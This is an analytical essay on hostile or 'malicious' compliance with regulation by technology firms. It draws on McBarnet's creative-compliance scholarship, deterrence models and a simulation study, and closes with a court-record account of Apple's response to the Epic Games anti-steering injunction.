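# Hostile compliance with regulation by technology firms: cases, detection, and what enforcement history suggests

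## What hostile compliance is and how it differs from breaking the law

Hostile compliance is conduct that meets the wording of a rule, or that a firm presents as meeting it, while defeating the rule's purpose. Journalists often call it malicious compliance, a phrase from the workplace that describes employees following an order to the letter although they know the result will be bad. By January 2024 the trade press was applying the phrase to companies. *Apple accused of 'malicious compliance' with EU DMA rules* (2024), a Telecoms.com article, used it for Apple's response to a new European competition law and also called that response "bad-faith regulatory compliance". Legal scholars had by then studied such conduct for decades under other names, mostly in tax and accounting.

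### Related terms

The sociologist of law Doreen McBarnet, who did much of her work on the subject with Christopher Whelan, uses the term "creative compliance". *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) illustrates it with the ways people can respond to a tax bill. They can pay, willingly or with complaints. They can cheat by inventing expenses or carrying cash abroad. Or, if they can afford it, they can have lawyers restructure their affairs so that the tax no longer applies. Only the last is creative compliance, and much of its appeal is that the taxpayer can call it "perfectly legal".

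Her best example is the "orphan subsidiary", which well-known British companies used in the 1980s to hide debt. A parent company had to include its subsidiaries' debts in its own accounts. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity capital or controlled the composition of B's board. So B would issue two classes of shares in equal amounts, one to A and the other to A's bank. Each appointed half the directors, but A's directors had twice as many votes. A therefore won every vote while owning only half the capital and appointing only half the board. Because B was not legally a subsidiary, it could borrow heavily without any of the debt appearing in A's accounts.

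In his 1996 book *Ill-Gotten Gains*, the law professor Leo Katz wrote about a similar subject, which he called avoision, a blend of "avoidance" and "evasion". Kirkus Reviews quotes him on acts "hovering in the limbo between legitimate avoidance and illegitimate evasion". Avoision refers to this legal grey area, while McBarnet's term refers to the work that lawyers do to place a client in it.

Symbolic compliance need not involve any plan to defeat a law. Edelman (2016), in *Working Law*, examined how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act. Virtually all of them adopted antidiscrimination policies, yet women and minorities remained underrepresented, above all in senior posts. Edelman argues that because the law was broad and ambiguous, managers had to decide what it meant from day to day, and they often settled on procedures that changed little. Courts then treated the existence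 of a policy or a training programme as a sign of fair practice without asking whether it worked. Krawiec points out in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* that in many fields American law reduces the liability of organisations that can show "effective" internal compliance systems, although there is little evidence that those systems deter prohibited conduct.

In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), Waldman extended Edelman's argument to data protection. He drew on interviews with engineers, privacy professionals and executives of firms that sell compliance products to argue that trainings, audits and paper trails were taking the place of real protection. Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019) reported Waldman's findings but also quoted a critic in the field who thought it "a false conclusion" that privacy assessments do not work. The disagreement is hard to settle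 from documents alone, because an assessment that changed a product can look the same on file as one filled in for show.

The newest of these terms, adversarial compliance, is a heading in *You Still See Me*, a paper on privacy technology by Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian (2024). The paper describes how engineering can do what McBarnet's lawyers did with share classes. Data protection duties mostly attach to personal data, so they weaken or lapse once a firm can say that it never held any. In 2018, for example, Mastercard sold Google customer data that let Google learn whether its advertisements led to purchases in shops. Google said that its encryption prevented either company from seeing the other's personally identifiable information. Yew and colleagues accept that such cryptography can work as its designers promise. They object that the law measures protection by whether a firm can identify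 people, so a firm can comply while tracking people's behaviour more closely than before.

### A three-part test

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, turned the idea of avoision into a working test. To predict how firms might get round the EU's AI Act, they kept only strategies that complied with the letter of the law, ran contrary to its intent, and were economically rational, for instance by costing less than ordinary compliance.

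One of their historical examples is Chrysler's 2001 "mini-cruiser", which the company designed to count as a light truck because American environmental rules were stricter for passenger cars. The vehicle complied with the letter of the law because it fit the category, and Chrysler gained by facing lighter requirements. It is harder to show that the design met the remaining condition, defeating the law's intent. If legislators went easier on trucks because people need them for hauling loads, then putting a family car in that category defeats the purpose. If they meant only to classify vehicles by design features, Chrysler did what the rules allowed. In most disputes about hostile compliance, both sides agree on what the firm did but disagree about what the rule was for.

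The three conditions test only whether the conduct is profitable, not the firm's state of mind, although the word "hostile" suggests bad faith. A firm can profit from a reading of the law that it sincerely holds. A strategy that meets the conditions is therefore grounds for suspicion, but a charge of bad faith needs further evidence.

### Conduct that resembles it

In an open violation, the firm breaks the rule and does not pretend otherwise, perhaps because the fine is cheaper than obeying. In concealment, the firm breaks the rule and hides the evidence. A firm engaged in hostile compliance can often show regulators exactly what it did, because its defence rests on the wording of the rule. A single case can combine these categories. McBarnet describes Australian barristers who left millions of dollars of tax unpaid, which was plain non-compliance, and then made creative use of bankruptcy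 law by going bankrupt in what looked like a planned way.

Withdrawing a service is harder to classify. Canada's Online News Act of 2023 required large platforms that carry news to negotiate payments to publishers. That August, Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada so that the duty no longer applied to it. Taken literally, this passes the three-part test: Meta kept to the text, publishers did not get the money the Act was meant to bring them, and Meta avoided the payments. But Meta also gave up the activity that the law regulated, whereas Chrysler kept selling its car and the British companies kept control of their orphan subsidiaries. It is sensible to exclude firms that give up the regulated activity from the definition of hostile compliance, though people who regard Meta's move as retaliation against the legislature will find this too generous.

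Lobbyists try to change the text of a law, while firms engaged in hostile compliance work with the text as it stands. Yew and colleagues leave lobbying and the drafting of technical standards out of their taxonomy for AI law, calling them merely adjacent to avoision. The distinction is less clear once a law is in force. After British courts adopted a broad doctrine against tax avoidance in the 1980s, professional bodies lobbied the Inland Revenue, which negotiated with them over how far it would apply the doctrine.

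Honest error is the related category that firms most often invoke. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) distinguishes firms that want to comply with data protection law but may break it by accident from firms with ill intentions. Regulators should treat the two differently, because guidance helps the first group but only strict enforcement is likely to change the second. Some people do the reverse of hostile compliance and break a rule's wording to serve its purpose. *Creative Non-compliance*, a 2021 study of the British lockdown, found people who justified breaking Covid-19 restrictions by saying they were respecting the restrictions' purpose.

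### When nobody yet knows what the letter requires

The test first requires that the conduct meet the letter of the law, which is often impossible to check at the time. McBarnet writes that whether a scheme is legal is "an unanswerable question, until it has won or lost in court", and often the claim of legality succeeds only because nobody contests it. Yew and colleagues similarly acknowledge that courts had yet to interpret the AI Act, and that court rulings might make some of the strategies they predict implausible. A case can therefore begin as hostile compliance and be ruled an ordinary violation years later. For this reason, the definition has to include conduct that a firm merely presents as meeting the wording. Otherwise, each ruling against a firm would retroactively remove its case from the category, leaving only the schemes that won.

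The delay also gives firms a serious argument that they followed the text and the authorities later changed their demands. Sometimes the record supports them. In the Argyll case in 1981, the British authorities won a prosecution against directors whose group accounts counted another company before its takeover was complete. The directors had argued that they already controlled it in practice. After the verdict, the Department of Trade stated that companies must adhere strictly to the legal definitions. The state had thus helped create a position that companies with orphan subsidiaries exploited, since they could then say the law required them to keep those subsidiaries out of the accounts.

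Records of what people said while making a decision are the most direct evidence of whether a firm acted in bad faith or on a reasonable reading of the law. McBarnet (2010), in *Financial Engineering or Legal Engineering?*, quotes interviews with bank lawyers from before the 2008 financial crisis. One described how traders found out what clients wanted, worked out the pricing and then asked "what legal hurdles are there?" Another said that when law is inconvenient to a proposal, "the lawyer must get round it". These interviews are good evidence of a professional culture, but they are anonymous and cannot establish why a particular bank adopted a particular scheme. An investigator needs the firm's own emails, drafts and minutes for that.

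Such records can mislead too, because firms know that others may read them. In the Ramsay case, which launched the British anti-avoidance doctrine, judges remarked that a chain of self-cancelling transactions had "no business purpose" and was "all over by lunch". Later schemes ran longer and came with a business purpose, which the participants recorded with what one of McBarnet's interviewees called "careful minuting". A candid message that suggests bad faith is therefore stronger evidence of a firm's motives than a tidy record of good reasons.

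Conduct may be more telling, and one sign of hostile compliance is an arrangement that makes no sense except as a response to the rule. When Britain proposed to put value added tax on domestic fuel, some institutions, including university residences, sold their boilers to a separate company but kept them in the basement. The company could reclaim the tax on fuel and sold the institution hot water, which carried no tax. Another sign is a new workaround after the authorities clarify the rule, since a firm that had honestly misread it can be expected to change course. British employers paid bonuses in shares to avoid national insurance contributions, and when the government extended the charge to anything traded on a recognised exchange, they switched to fine wine. Neither sign is conclusive, because law-abiding firms also arrange their affairs around taxes, but a series of new workarounds is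 difficult to explain as confusion. Apple's dispute with Epic Games involves a separate legal question, which is whether a firm must honour the spirit of a court order as well as its terms.

### Rules, standards and the laws that apply

Lawyers distinguish rules, which fix in advance exactly what is allowed, from standards, which state an aim and leave someone to judge each case against it. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. Rules are predictable and easy to apply, but a precise threshold also makes it easier for people to arrange their affairs to avoid it, as with the orphan subsidiary, which depended on the words "more than half".

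British regulators tried the obvious remedy, which is to legislate by broad standards rather than detailed rules. A new accounting principle required companies to report the substance of their transactions, whatever their legal form. It took nine years and four drafts because critics called it vague and impractical. Demands for guidance led to worked examples, which some companies then treated as new rules. The enforcement panel could override literal compliance whenever accounts failed to give "a true and fair view", but McBarnet reports that by 2001 it had never used that power against creative compliance. A loss in court could have weakened the principle everywhere, and the panel's chairman thought its powers "draconian". Companies also found ways around even the broader definition of a subsidiary that Parliament adopted in 1989, which depended on whether a parent "actually exercised"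 control. They set up joint ventures split evenly between two owners and said that neither owner exercised control.

Precise rules invite firms to design around them, but Edelman's study of employers points to the opposite weakness in broad ones. The breadth of civil rights law let managers define their own obligations and respond with symbolic measures. Dickinson (2024), in *The Patterns of Digital Deception*, nonetheless prefers general prohibitions for online fraud. He argues that new restrictions on particular technologies burden every legitimate user, while scammers change tools or ignore the law, so the money is better spent on enforcing existing bans on deception. That argument fits fraudsters better than large platforms, which have reputations and assets to protect and strong reasons to stay within the letter of the law.

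Technology law uses both forms. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since 2018, requires a legal basis, such as consent or contract, for any processing of personal data. The EU cookie rules, part of the older ePrivacy Directive, require websites to get consent before storing or reading information on a user's device, unless doing so is strictly necessary for the service.

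The Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes duties on gatekeepers, the large platform companies that the European Commission designates according to set thresholds. Mondaq's *European Commission Enforces App Developer Rights Under the DMA* listed seven: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. They must, for example, let app developers tell users about offers elsewhere and allow rival app stores. Since March 2024, they have also had to submit reports explaining how they comply, according to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow. The DMA further requires that a gatekeeper's measures achieve the law's objectives in practice, and its anti-circumvention clause forbids defeating its obligations by indirect means. A gatekeeper that keeps to the letter of the DMA while defeating its purpose therefore violates it, and the dispute is over what counts as effective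 compliance.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how online platforms handle illegal content and explain their moderation decisions. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks their services create, keep a public archive of advertisements and give approved researchers access to data.

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties according to risk. The heaviest apply to "high-risk" systems, and separate duties apply to general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The Act combines a standard with a rule. The standard is that a general-purpose model has extra obligations if it has "high-impact capabilities". The rule is that a model is presumed to have them once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

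American states have written their own AI laws. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers of advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Colorado's 2024 law addressed discrimination by systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home.

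## Models of why a firm would comply in this way

Economists usually explain law-breaking by comparing what an offender gains with what the offender risks. The standard version is Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay that the economist Gary Becker first published in 1968. It assumes that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. Becker meant this to cover tax evasion and other white-collar violations as well as theft and murder, so it transfers easily to companies. The expected value of an offence is

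EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where p is the probability of conviction, f is the punishment in money terms, Y is the income from the offence and U is the value the offender places on a given income. For an offender who is indifferent to risk, this simplifies to Y − pf. The offence pays if the gain exceeds the probability of conviction times the punishment.

If deterrence depends only on pf, the chance of conviction multiplied by the fine, a government can halve the chance of conviction, double the fine and deter just as many people. Doing so saves money, because police and courts are expensive while a fine only moves money from the offender to the state. Becker concluded that the cheapest policy against risk-neutral offenders is to convict very few of them and fine those few very heavily. This does not hold for offenders who like risk, because the chance of conviction deters them more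 than the size of the punishment does, and early studies of American felonies suggested that most offenders liked risk. A large company that makes many such decisions is probably closer to risk-neutral, though its individual managers may not be.

### Adding delay

Becker's basic model has no term for time, which is often what a firm gains by arguing over the wording of a rule. A simple extension for a risk-neutral firm is

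net gain = mT − pF − L

where m is the profit the firm keeps each month, T is the number of months until it must change, p is the chance of a finding against it, F is the penalty and L is the legal cost.

In an example with invented numbers, a law requires a platform to open its service to rivals. The platform adopts a design that meets the law's wording but keeps rivals out, which preserves €10 million of profit a month. It expects to drop the design after 36 months, when either a ruling against it takes effect or a planned amendment closes the loophole. It estimates a 50% chance of an adverse ruling, a €200 million fine if that happens, and €20 million in legal costs. The design then preserves €360 million of profit at an expected cost of €120 million, a net gain of €240 million. The firm would break even only if it had to change the design after 12 months or faced a fine of €680 million.

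Now suppose the law caps the fine at €400 million. Even the maximum fine would leave the firm €140 million ahead. Becker's answer to a low chance of conviction is a bigger fine, which the cap rules out. To deter the firm, the regulator would have to raise the chance of a ruling above 85% or force the change within 22 months.

A periodic penalty payment affects only the last part of the delay. Suppose any ruling comes in month 24, and the firm would normally keep its design for another 12 months while it appealed. A payment of €1 million a day, or about €30 million a month, would cost the firm three times what it earned from the design, so it would drop the design as soon as it lost. But it would still have two years of profit, or three if no ruling came. With the original €200 million fine, the design remains worth €180 million. If the payment were only €5 million a month, the firm would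 pay it and keep the design. The payment would also lose its effect if a court suspended it during the appeal.

The profits a firm must repay grow with the delay, so a firm that loses gains nothing from having held out longer. If the platform has to repay the full €360 million on top of the €200 million fine, its expected gain falls to €60 million, which is still positive because it has an even chance of keeping everything. The platform can expect to lose money on the design only if repayment is combined with the maximum fine.

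| Measure (invented figures, € million) | Expected profit before penalties | Expected fines and repayment | Legal cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 200 | 360 | 100 | 20 | 240 |
| Fine at the cap of 400 | 360 | 200 | 20 | 140 |
| Fine of 200 and periodic payments of 30 a month | 300 | 100 | 20 | 180 |
| Fine of 200 and repayment of profits | 360 | 280 | 20 | 60 |
| Fine of 400 and repayment of profits | 360 | 380 | 20 | −40 |

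The model also explains why a firm would bother with the wording. A platform that openly ignored the law might face a near-certain fine of €400 million within a year, and would lose €300 million. A plausible legal argument makes a finding less likely and delays it further because, as McBarnet points out, an agency must contest the claim to compliance before it can apply sanctions. The argument may also reduce the penalty. A tax scheme can fail in court without anyone branding it a fraud, and McBarnet has called this function of creative compliance "fraud insurance".

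The chance of a finding is low in some areas because regulators have few staff. Dickinson reports that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue a few dozen online fraud cases a year, while reports of such fraud rose from 181,297 in 2019 to 358,882 in 2023. Large platforms are much easier to find than scammers, but regulators may still not know what happens inside their systems. Lancieri, writing about data protection law in the United States and Europe, argues that this lack of information, together with market power, lets companies behave strategically and undermine compliance. In the formula, poor information lowers p, and market power protects m because dissatisfied customers have few alternatives.

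The formula leaves out reputation, interest on the money and any rivals that go out of business during the delay. Outsiders rarely know the figures a firm used, although Apple's revenue estimates became public in its litigation with Epic Games.

### Precise rules and vague standards

How a law is written affects the chance that a firm will be found in breach, and a firm just inside a precise threshold has almost no chance of it. McBarnet argues that creative compliance works particularly well under rigid rules, whose wording can serve as "recipes for avoidance", although regulators often worry about firms exploiting uncertainty. Lawyers look for definitions with precise boundaries, exemptions that a client can restructure itself to fit, and gaps that let them ask "where does it say I can't do that?" McBarnet adds that the form of the law is only half the explanation, because someone must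 also regard the law as material to work on and have the money or know-how to do it.

The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite argues that precise rules can be less certain than broad principles. Legislators answer each workaround with another rule, which gives well-advised firms more provisions to play off against one another. He thinks precise rules suit simple and stable conduct, such as driving at a certain speed, while principles give more certainty where conduct is complex, changes quickly and involves a lot of money. Principles still need courts willing to use them. *Responsive Regulation, Tax Compliance, and Tax Avoidance*, which draws on Braithwaite, describes broad rules against tax abuse as essential to public trust but notoriously hard to apply in countries whose tax codes consist of detailed rules.

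Pinder's *The coherent principles approach to tax law design* described an Australian government plan to phase in principles-based tax law and argued that such law could be more certain and less complex than the existing kind. Deutsch (2018), in *The old chestnut*, asked what had become of the plan. The capital gains tax rules filled more than 400 pages and the fringe benefits rules more than 250. Because the government mostly went on writing detailed rules, the Australian experience provides little evidence on whether principles reduce avoidance. *Improving (not perfecting) tax legislation* recommends persevering with principles in suitable cases but concedes that they will not solve every problem.

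When a standard is vague, firms are the first to interpret it, as Edelman's employers were. The same can happen in private homes. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao, 2026) reports that after Jordan passed a data protection law that was unclear about homes, households that had justified monitoring their domestic workers as a security measure began to justify it as legal.

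### How a firm's own procedures become proof of compliance

In the deterrence model, the law stays fixed while the firm decides how to respond. Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity holds that firms' responses also change what the law means. In Waldman's summary, the process begins with a law that is vague about its goal but gives credit for procedures. Under American civil rights law, the Supreme Court suggested in *Meritor* (1986) that a good grievance procedure might help shield an employer from liability for sexual harassment. In *Faragher* (1998), it made reasonable preventive measures part of a formal defence.

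Human resources staff and lawyers treated anti-discrimination law as a litigation risk. They set up policies and complaint offices, which spread as professionals copied one another. Employees took complaints to the company's own officers, and if a case did reach court, the two sides often argued about the procedures instead of the alleged discrimination.

Judges first mentioned the procedures, then treated them as relevant evidence, and finally took their mere existence as sufficient. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues studied this last step in *When organizations rule* and found that judges increasingly deferred to such procedures. A firm that understood this could lower its chance of an adverse finding by setting up a compliance department. But Edelman's theory does not require such a calculation, and staff who sincerely believe in their procedures can produce the same result. Procedures are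 also not always empty, since a non-discrimination policy, for example, can be a first step towards changing a company. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) lists as an open question the conditions under which symbolic structures might work.

Waldman argues that privacy law is going the same way. The FTC has made most of its privacy law through settlements, so the companies it regulates have helped write the terms. It has also judged data security against the industry's usual practice. A 2011 order required Facebook to undergo regular privacy assessments, but these relied on statements from its own officers. Waldman says this allowed the company to lie to the FTC routinely. The GDPR also relies on procedures. It requires many firms to assess risky uses of data in advance and to appoint a data protection officer, who may have no influence over product design.

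The evidence that authorities defer to these structures is weaker for privacy than for employment. One of Waldman's examples is a privacy seal that TRUSTe sold to websites, which the FTC mentioned in its case against the retailer Toysmart. But the seal did not stop the FTC from suing Toysmart, and the agency later sued TRUSTe for failing to recheck the sites it had certified. Waldman acknowledges that the process is incomplete and that many privacy professionals work hard to protect consumers.

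### A simulation of firms learning a rule

Some governments want to publish rules in machine-readable form, so that software can check whether a firm complies. In *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, Xufeng He (2026) used a simulation to study whether this would also help firms find the limits of what the law allows. Each simulated market has 80 firms, a regulator and consumers, and runs for 240 periods. Every firm has a risk score for its conduct, and the law sets a maximum score, initially 0.58.

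The firms choose among seven strategies: over-compliance, ordinary compliance, lean compliance, testing the boundary, an aggressive edge strategy, shifting to a loophole, and open noncompliance. Over-compliance costs the most and does the least harm, while open noncompliance is the reverse. Loophole shifting is the closest to hostile compliance, because firms that use it aim for a score inside the limit but do more harm than under any other strategy except open noncompliance. Through a simple form of reinforcement learning, firms keep a running estimate of how well each strategy pays in each situation. They also sometimes copy profitable competitors.

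The main measure is boundary mass, the share of firms that are legal but only just:

B<sub>t</sub> = (number of firms with 0 ≤ θ<sub>t</sub> − r<sub>it</sub> ≤ ε) ÷ N

Here θ<sub>t</sub> is the legal limit at time t, r<sub>it</sub> is the risk score of firm i, N is the number of firms and ε is the width of the band, which the simulation sets at 0.045. At the initial limit, a firm counts if its score lies between 0.535 and 0.58. The model calculates this separately for firms' actual behavior and for the regulator's measurements, because a more precise measurement could make firms appear to cluster even if none had moved.

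He compared five regulatory regimes, running each 30 times with matching random seeds. The results are averages over the last 30% of each run.

| Regime | Boundary mass (actual conduct) | Consumer harm | Share of firms over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous rules, never updated | 0.367 | 0.175 | 0.223 |
| Machine-readable rules, never updated | 0.411 | 0.202 | 0.271 |
| Machine-readable rules, updated in response to harm or clustering | 0.409 | 0.194 | 0.224 |
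| Regulator that learns by trial and error | 0.382 | 0.183 | 0.185 |
| Updates with randomised audits and an outcome check | 0.380 | 0.177 | 0.211 |

Machine-readable rules moved more firms to the boundary and increased harm. Measured boundary mass rose from 0.281 to 0.403, more than actual boundary mass did, so a regulator looking only at its own data would have overestimated the change in conduct. Ordinary updates reduced harm slightly but had no reliable effect on clustering, because many firms moved to the new boundary. The learning regulator reduced both harm and clustering more than ordinary updates did, but it changed the rules far more often than any other regulator.

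The last regime, which He calls anti-gaming design, randomised audits to make them less predictable and added an outcome check, which triggered interventions when a noisy and partly delayed measure of harm rose too high. It lowered both boundary mass and harm without increasing the expected number of audits. He then removed one part at a time in a smaller set of 12 runs. Harm was 0.177 with both parts, 0.179 without the randomisation and 0.197 without the outcome check. Replacing both parts with a one-third increase in the audit rate left harm at 0.196. The outcome check therefore accounted for most of the reduction in harm, which fits McBarnet's case for judging the substance of an arrangement over its form. Even so, the full design only brought harm back to about the level seen under the ambiguous rules.

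These results follow from the model's assumptions. He, the sole author, invented the costs and harms of each strategy and did not fit the model to any real market. The statistical tests measure variation between runs of the simulation, so they are not evidence about real firms. The model also assumes that machine-readable rules, besides clarifying the limit, make firms adjust faster, copy each other more and cause more harm through loopholes. When He switched on only the more precise measurement, boundary mass was 0.376, not far above the result for ambiguous rules.

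The simulation is also an imperfect model of hostile compliance. Open noncompliance was common, and because conduct changes gradually, some firms near the limit may have been in the process of crossing it. Loophole shifting became less common under machine-readable rules, falling from 14.5% to 11.4% of choices. When the band was widened to 0.08, the anti-gaming design no longer reduced boundary mass, because the band then also included firms practising ordinary lean compliance. The model has no courts, appeals or lobbying, so it cannot be used to test whether firms profit from delay.

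### The rival explanation: unclear or costly rules

A firm may also choose a cheap form of compliance because the rule is unclear or full compliance is expensive, without wanting to defeat the rule's purpose. The deterrence formula cannot distinguish the two motives, because it counts money saved by complying cheaply the same way as money earned by frustrating the law.

Confusion and calculation should produce different patterns of mistakes. Confused firms should err in both directions, with some doing more than the law requires at their own expense, while calculating firms should err almost entirely in their own favour. Confusion should also be most common among small firms with little legal advice, whereas McBarnet's account predicts the most creative compliance among firms that can afford the best lawyers.

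A firm's response to enforcement and guidance can also help test these models. If a regulator raises penalties or speeds up its cases without clarifying the rule, the deterrence model predicts better compliance, but a firm that does not understand the rule would still not know what to do. Clear guidance should help only the confused firm. Edelman's theory predicts that new guidance will produce more policies and training, but little change in results unless someone measures the results directly.

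Cost is harder to separate from strategy as a motive. If a firm only wants to save money, it should accept a cheap way to achieve the law's purpose when offered one. A firm whose revenue depends on defeating that purpose should refuse, and may even spend more on its workaround than ordinary compliance would cost. If the authorities did change their demands, as some firms say, those firms' original designs should match the guidance available when they adopted them.

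A firm's conduct often fits more than one explanation. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States. *Digital Markets and Hidden Noncompliance* examined how more than 2,500 apps in the Spanish Google Play store responded, and found that firms' privacy policies did not match where their apps sent data. A developer who copied a standard policy without checking the app's code would produce the same mismatch as one who hid the transfers.

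## Court records: Apple's response to the Epic Games injunction

In 2020 Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Apple over its App Store rules. Apple required developers to sell digital goods inside iPhone apps through its own payment system and usually kept 30% of the price. Its anti-steering rule also stopped developers from telling users about cheaper ways to pay elsewhere. Epic won only on the anti-steering rule. The dispute over whether Apple obeyed the resulting injunction made public the slides, emails and meeting notes in which Apple's managers had planned their response. Apple's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, a request for review filed with the US Supreme Court in May 2026, reprints the injunction and the two later rulings that quote those documents.

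### The injunction and Apple's new terms

Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in California, tried the case without a jury in 2021. She rejected Epic's federal antitrust claims and let Apple keep its payment system, but found that the anti-steering rule broke California's Unfair Competition Law because it kept users from making informed choices. Her injunction of 10 September 2021 permanently barred Apple from prohibiting developers from including in their apps any "buttons, external links, or other calls to action" that direct customers to other ways of paying. It also protected developers' right to write to customers who had given them their contact details. The order is a page long and does not address what Apple could charge.

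Appeals kept the injunction on hold from December 2021 until January 2024. On 16 January 2024, the day the Supreme Court declined to hear the first appeal, Apple deleted the old rule and filed a notice explaining how it would comply. Developers could now include links if they accepted Apple's conditions.

Apple's main condition was a 27% commission on any digital purchase that a customer made on the developer's website within seven days of following a link. Apple had never charged for purchases outside apps before. Some developers qualified for lower rates, down to 12%. Apple also let developers show a link in only one place in the app, away from any page where customers could buy through Apple, and made them choose its wording from five templates. Any button had to match the page's background, so it did not look like a button. Links could not carry a customer's login details to the website,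 so customers had to sign in again. After tapping a link, they saw a full-page warning that they were about to visit an external website and that Apple was not responsible for the privacy or security of purchases there.

Apple said these limits protected users, but it required no such warning when an app sold physical goods through an outside payment service, and it let developers use links that carried login details for other purposes. One of Apple's witnesses testified that he could think of no reason for the invisible button except to stifle competition. Restrictions that Apple applied only to what the injunction newly allowed are hard to explain except as a response to the injunction. The commission is harder to judge from outside, because a company may reasonably want payment for technology that developers use.

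### What a $100 sale was worth to the developer

Apple set the 27% commission by subtracting 3 percentage points from its usual 30% to account for payment processing, which developers would now pay for themselves. On a $100 sale inside the app, Apple takes $30 and handles the payment, leaving the developer $70. On a $100 link-out purchase, Apple takes $27 and the developer also pays a card processor. If processing costs 5%, for example, the developer keeps $68. The developer therefore earns less by linking out whenever processing costs more than 3%.

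| How the customer pays $100 | Apple's commission | Processing at 5% | Developer keeps | Average if 10% of buyers give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the app | $30 | Included | $70 | Not applicable |
| Link-out with a 27% commission | $27 | $5 | $68 | $61.20 |
| Link-out with no commission | $0 | $5 | $95 | $85.50 |

The last column accounts for what Apple called breakage, the customers who abandon a purchase because it takes them to a less convenient website. Even with no breakage, a developer would have to charge about $102.94 on its website to keep the same $70. That is more than the in-app price, although the purpose of steering is to offer customers a lower one.

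Matthew Fischer, who ran the App Store, told the judge he expected many purchases to happen after the seven-day window closed, which would lower the average commission to about 18%. In the example, the developer would then keep $77, and linking out would be worthwhile. But the judge found no evidence that Apple had relied on that estimate when choosing the rate. By May 2024, four months after the terms took effect, Apple could not show that any large developer was willing to accept them.

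### The first hearing and the order for documents

Epic asked the judge to enforce the injunction in March 2024, and she held six days of hearings that May. Because Epic had not sought Apple's internal documents beforehand, the evidence on how Apple chose its terms came largely from Apple's notice of compliance and its own witnesses. The witnesses testified that the commission rested on a study by the consulting firm Analysis Group. The firm valued Apple's platform technology at up to 30% of a developer's revenue, and valued its developer tools, distribution and other services separately. Epic could dispute those valuations, but could not show from the study alone whether Apple had used it to set the commission.

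During the testimony, Gonzalez Rogers came to suspect she was hearing a "reverse-engineered, litigation-ready justification". She ordered Apple to produce all its documents on how it had decided to comply. The dispute had been about whether Apple's reasons were plausible, but the documents let her check whether they were the ones its managers had discussed at the time.

Getting Apple's documents took months. By the end of September 2024 Apple had reviewed 1.5 million documents and handed over about 89,000, but it claimed legal privilege over more than a third of the relevant ones. A magistrate judge examined eleven samples and found most of the claims unsubstantiated. Apple then offered to review all 57,000 disputed documents again and dropped about 42% of its claims. Three special masters, outside reviewers hired by the two companies, checked the remaining claims and upheld about 89% of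 those they had reviewed by early 2025, so Apple had a good deal of genuine legal advice to protect. The hearing resumed for three days in February 2025, and the district judge ruled on 30 April.

By then Apple had operated under its own terms for more than 15 months since the injunction took effect. The judge concluded that "delay equaled profits". This delay is T in the deterrence model, the number of months by which a firm's monthly gain is multiplied, and the dispute over privilege helped extend it.

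### The choice between two proposals

The court issued the injunction on a Friday, and Apple's managers began discussing a commission the following Monday, at a meeting mainly about similar demands in South Korea. Someone wrote "is it fine to do?!" in the meeting notes, which also include the opinion that a commission was "ok under YGR" (the judge's initials). Apple paused the work when the appeal court suspended the injunction, and resumed it in spring 2023 after losing the appeal.

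On 18 May 2023, Apple managers considered two proposals. The first had no commission but restricted where developers could place links and what the links could look like. The second let developers place links almost anywhere and describe their prices freely, but included a 27% commission. Apple eventually combined the commission from the second with the restrictions from the first.

| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 | Terms introduced in January 2024 |
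|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on link-out purchases | None | 27% | 27% |
| Placement and design of links | Restricted | Largely free | Restricted |
| Apple's estimate of the effect on its revenue | Hundreds of millions to billions of dollars | Tens of millions of dollars | Not in the ruling |

The public version of the ruling blacks out the sums, and the two estimates rest on different assumptions. For Proposal 1, Apple assumed that developers of all sizes would offer links and that 10% to 25% of customers would use them. For Proposal 2, it considered only the 10 or 50 largest developers, because it expected a 27% commission to deter the rest. The low estimate for Proposal 2 is therefore evidence that Apple expected few developers to take up the offer. Carson Oliver, a senior App Store manager, testified that Apple saw competitive pressure from commission-free links as a key risk of Proposal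 1. He acknowledged that this pressure was one of the goals of the injunction.

Apple had good reason to expect low take-up. That May, the dating app Bumble told Apple that payment processing cost considerably more than 3% and that developers would lose money on such terms. Apple's own estimates from February also suggested this. By October 2022, only one developer had joined similar programmes in the Netherlands and South Korea. For a meeting with Tim Cook, the chief executive, on 1 June, staff prepared a chart of possible discounts from the 30% rate. They entered no revenue loss for discounts of 3% and 5%, only a note that switching might not be "economically viable" for developers. Other notes describe a plan to prepare models "in the spectrum of what we think the judge will accept" and to "start with the minimum".

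Even if the commission alone made links unprofitable, Apple may have added the restrictions because it could not predict how many developers would accept a loss in order to deal with their customers directly. Its staff listed this risk under Proposal 2. Extra friction would have discouraged those developers too. Apple studied how much breakage (customers abandoning purchases) it would take for developers to earn less from links than from its own system. The staff who drafted the warning page chose the phrase "external website" because it "sounds scary", and discussed how to make the page "even worse". Epic Games wrote in its brief opposing Supreme Court review that Cook personally demanded harsher wording.

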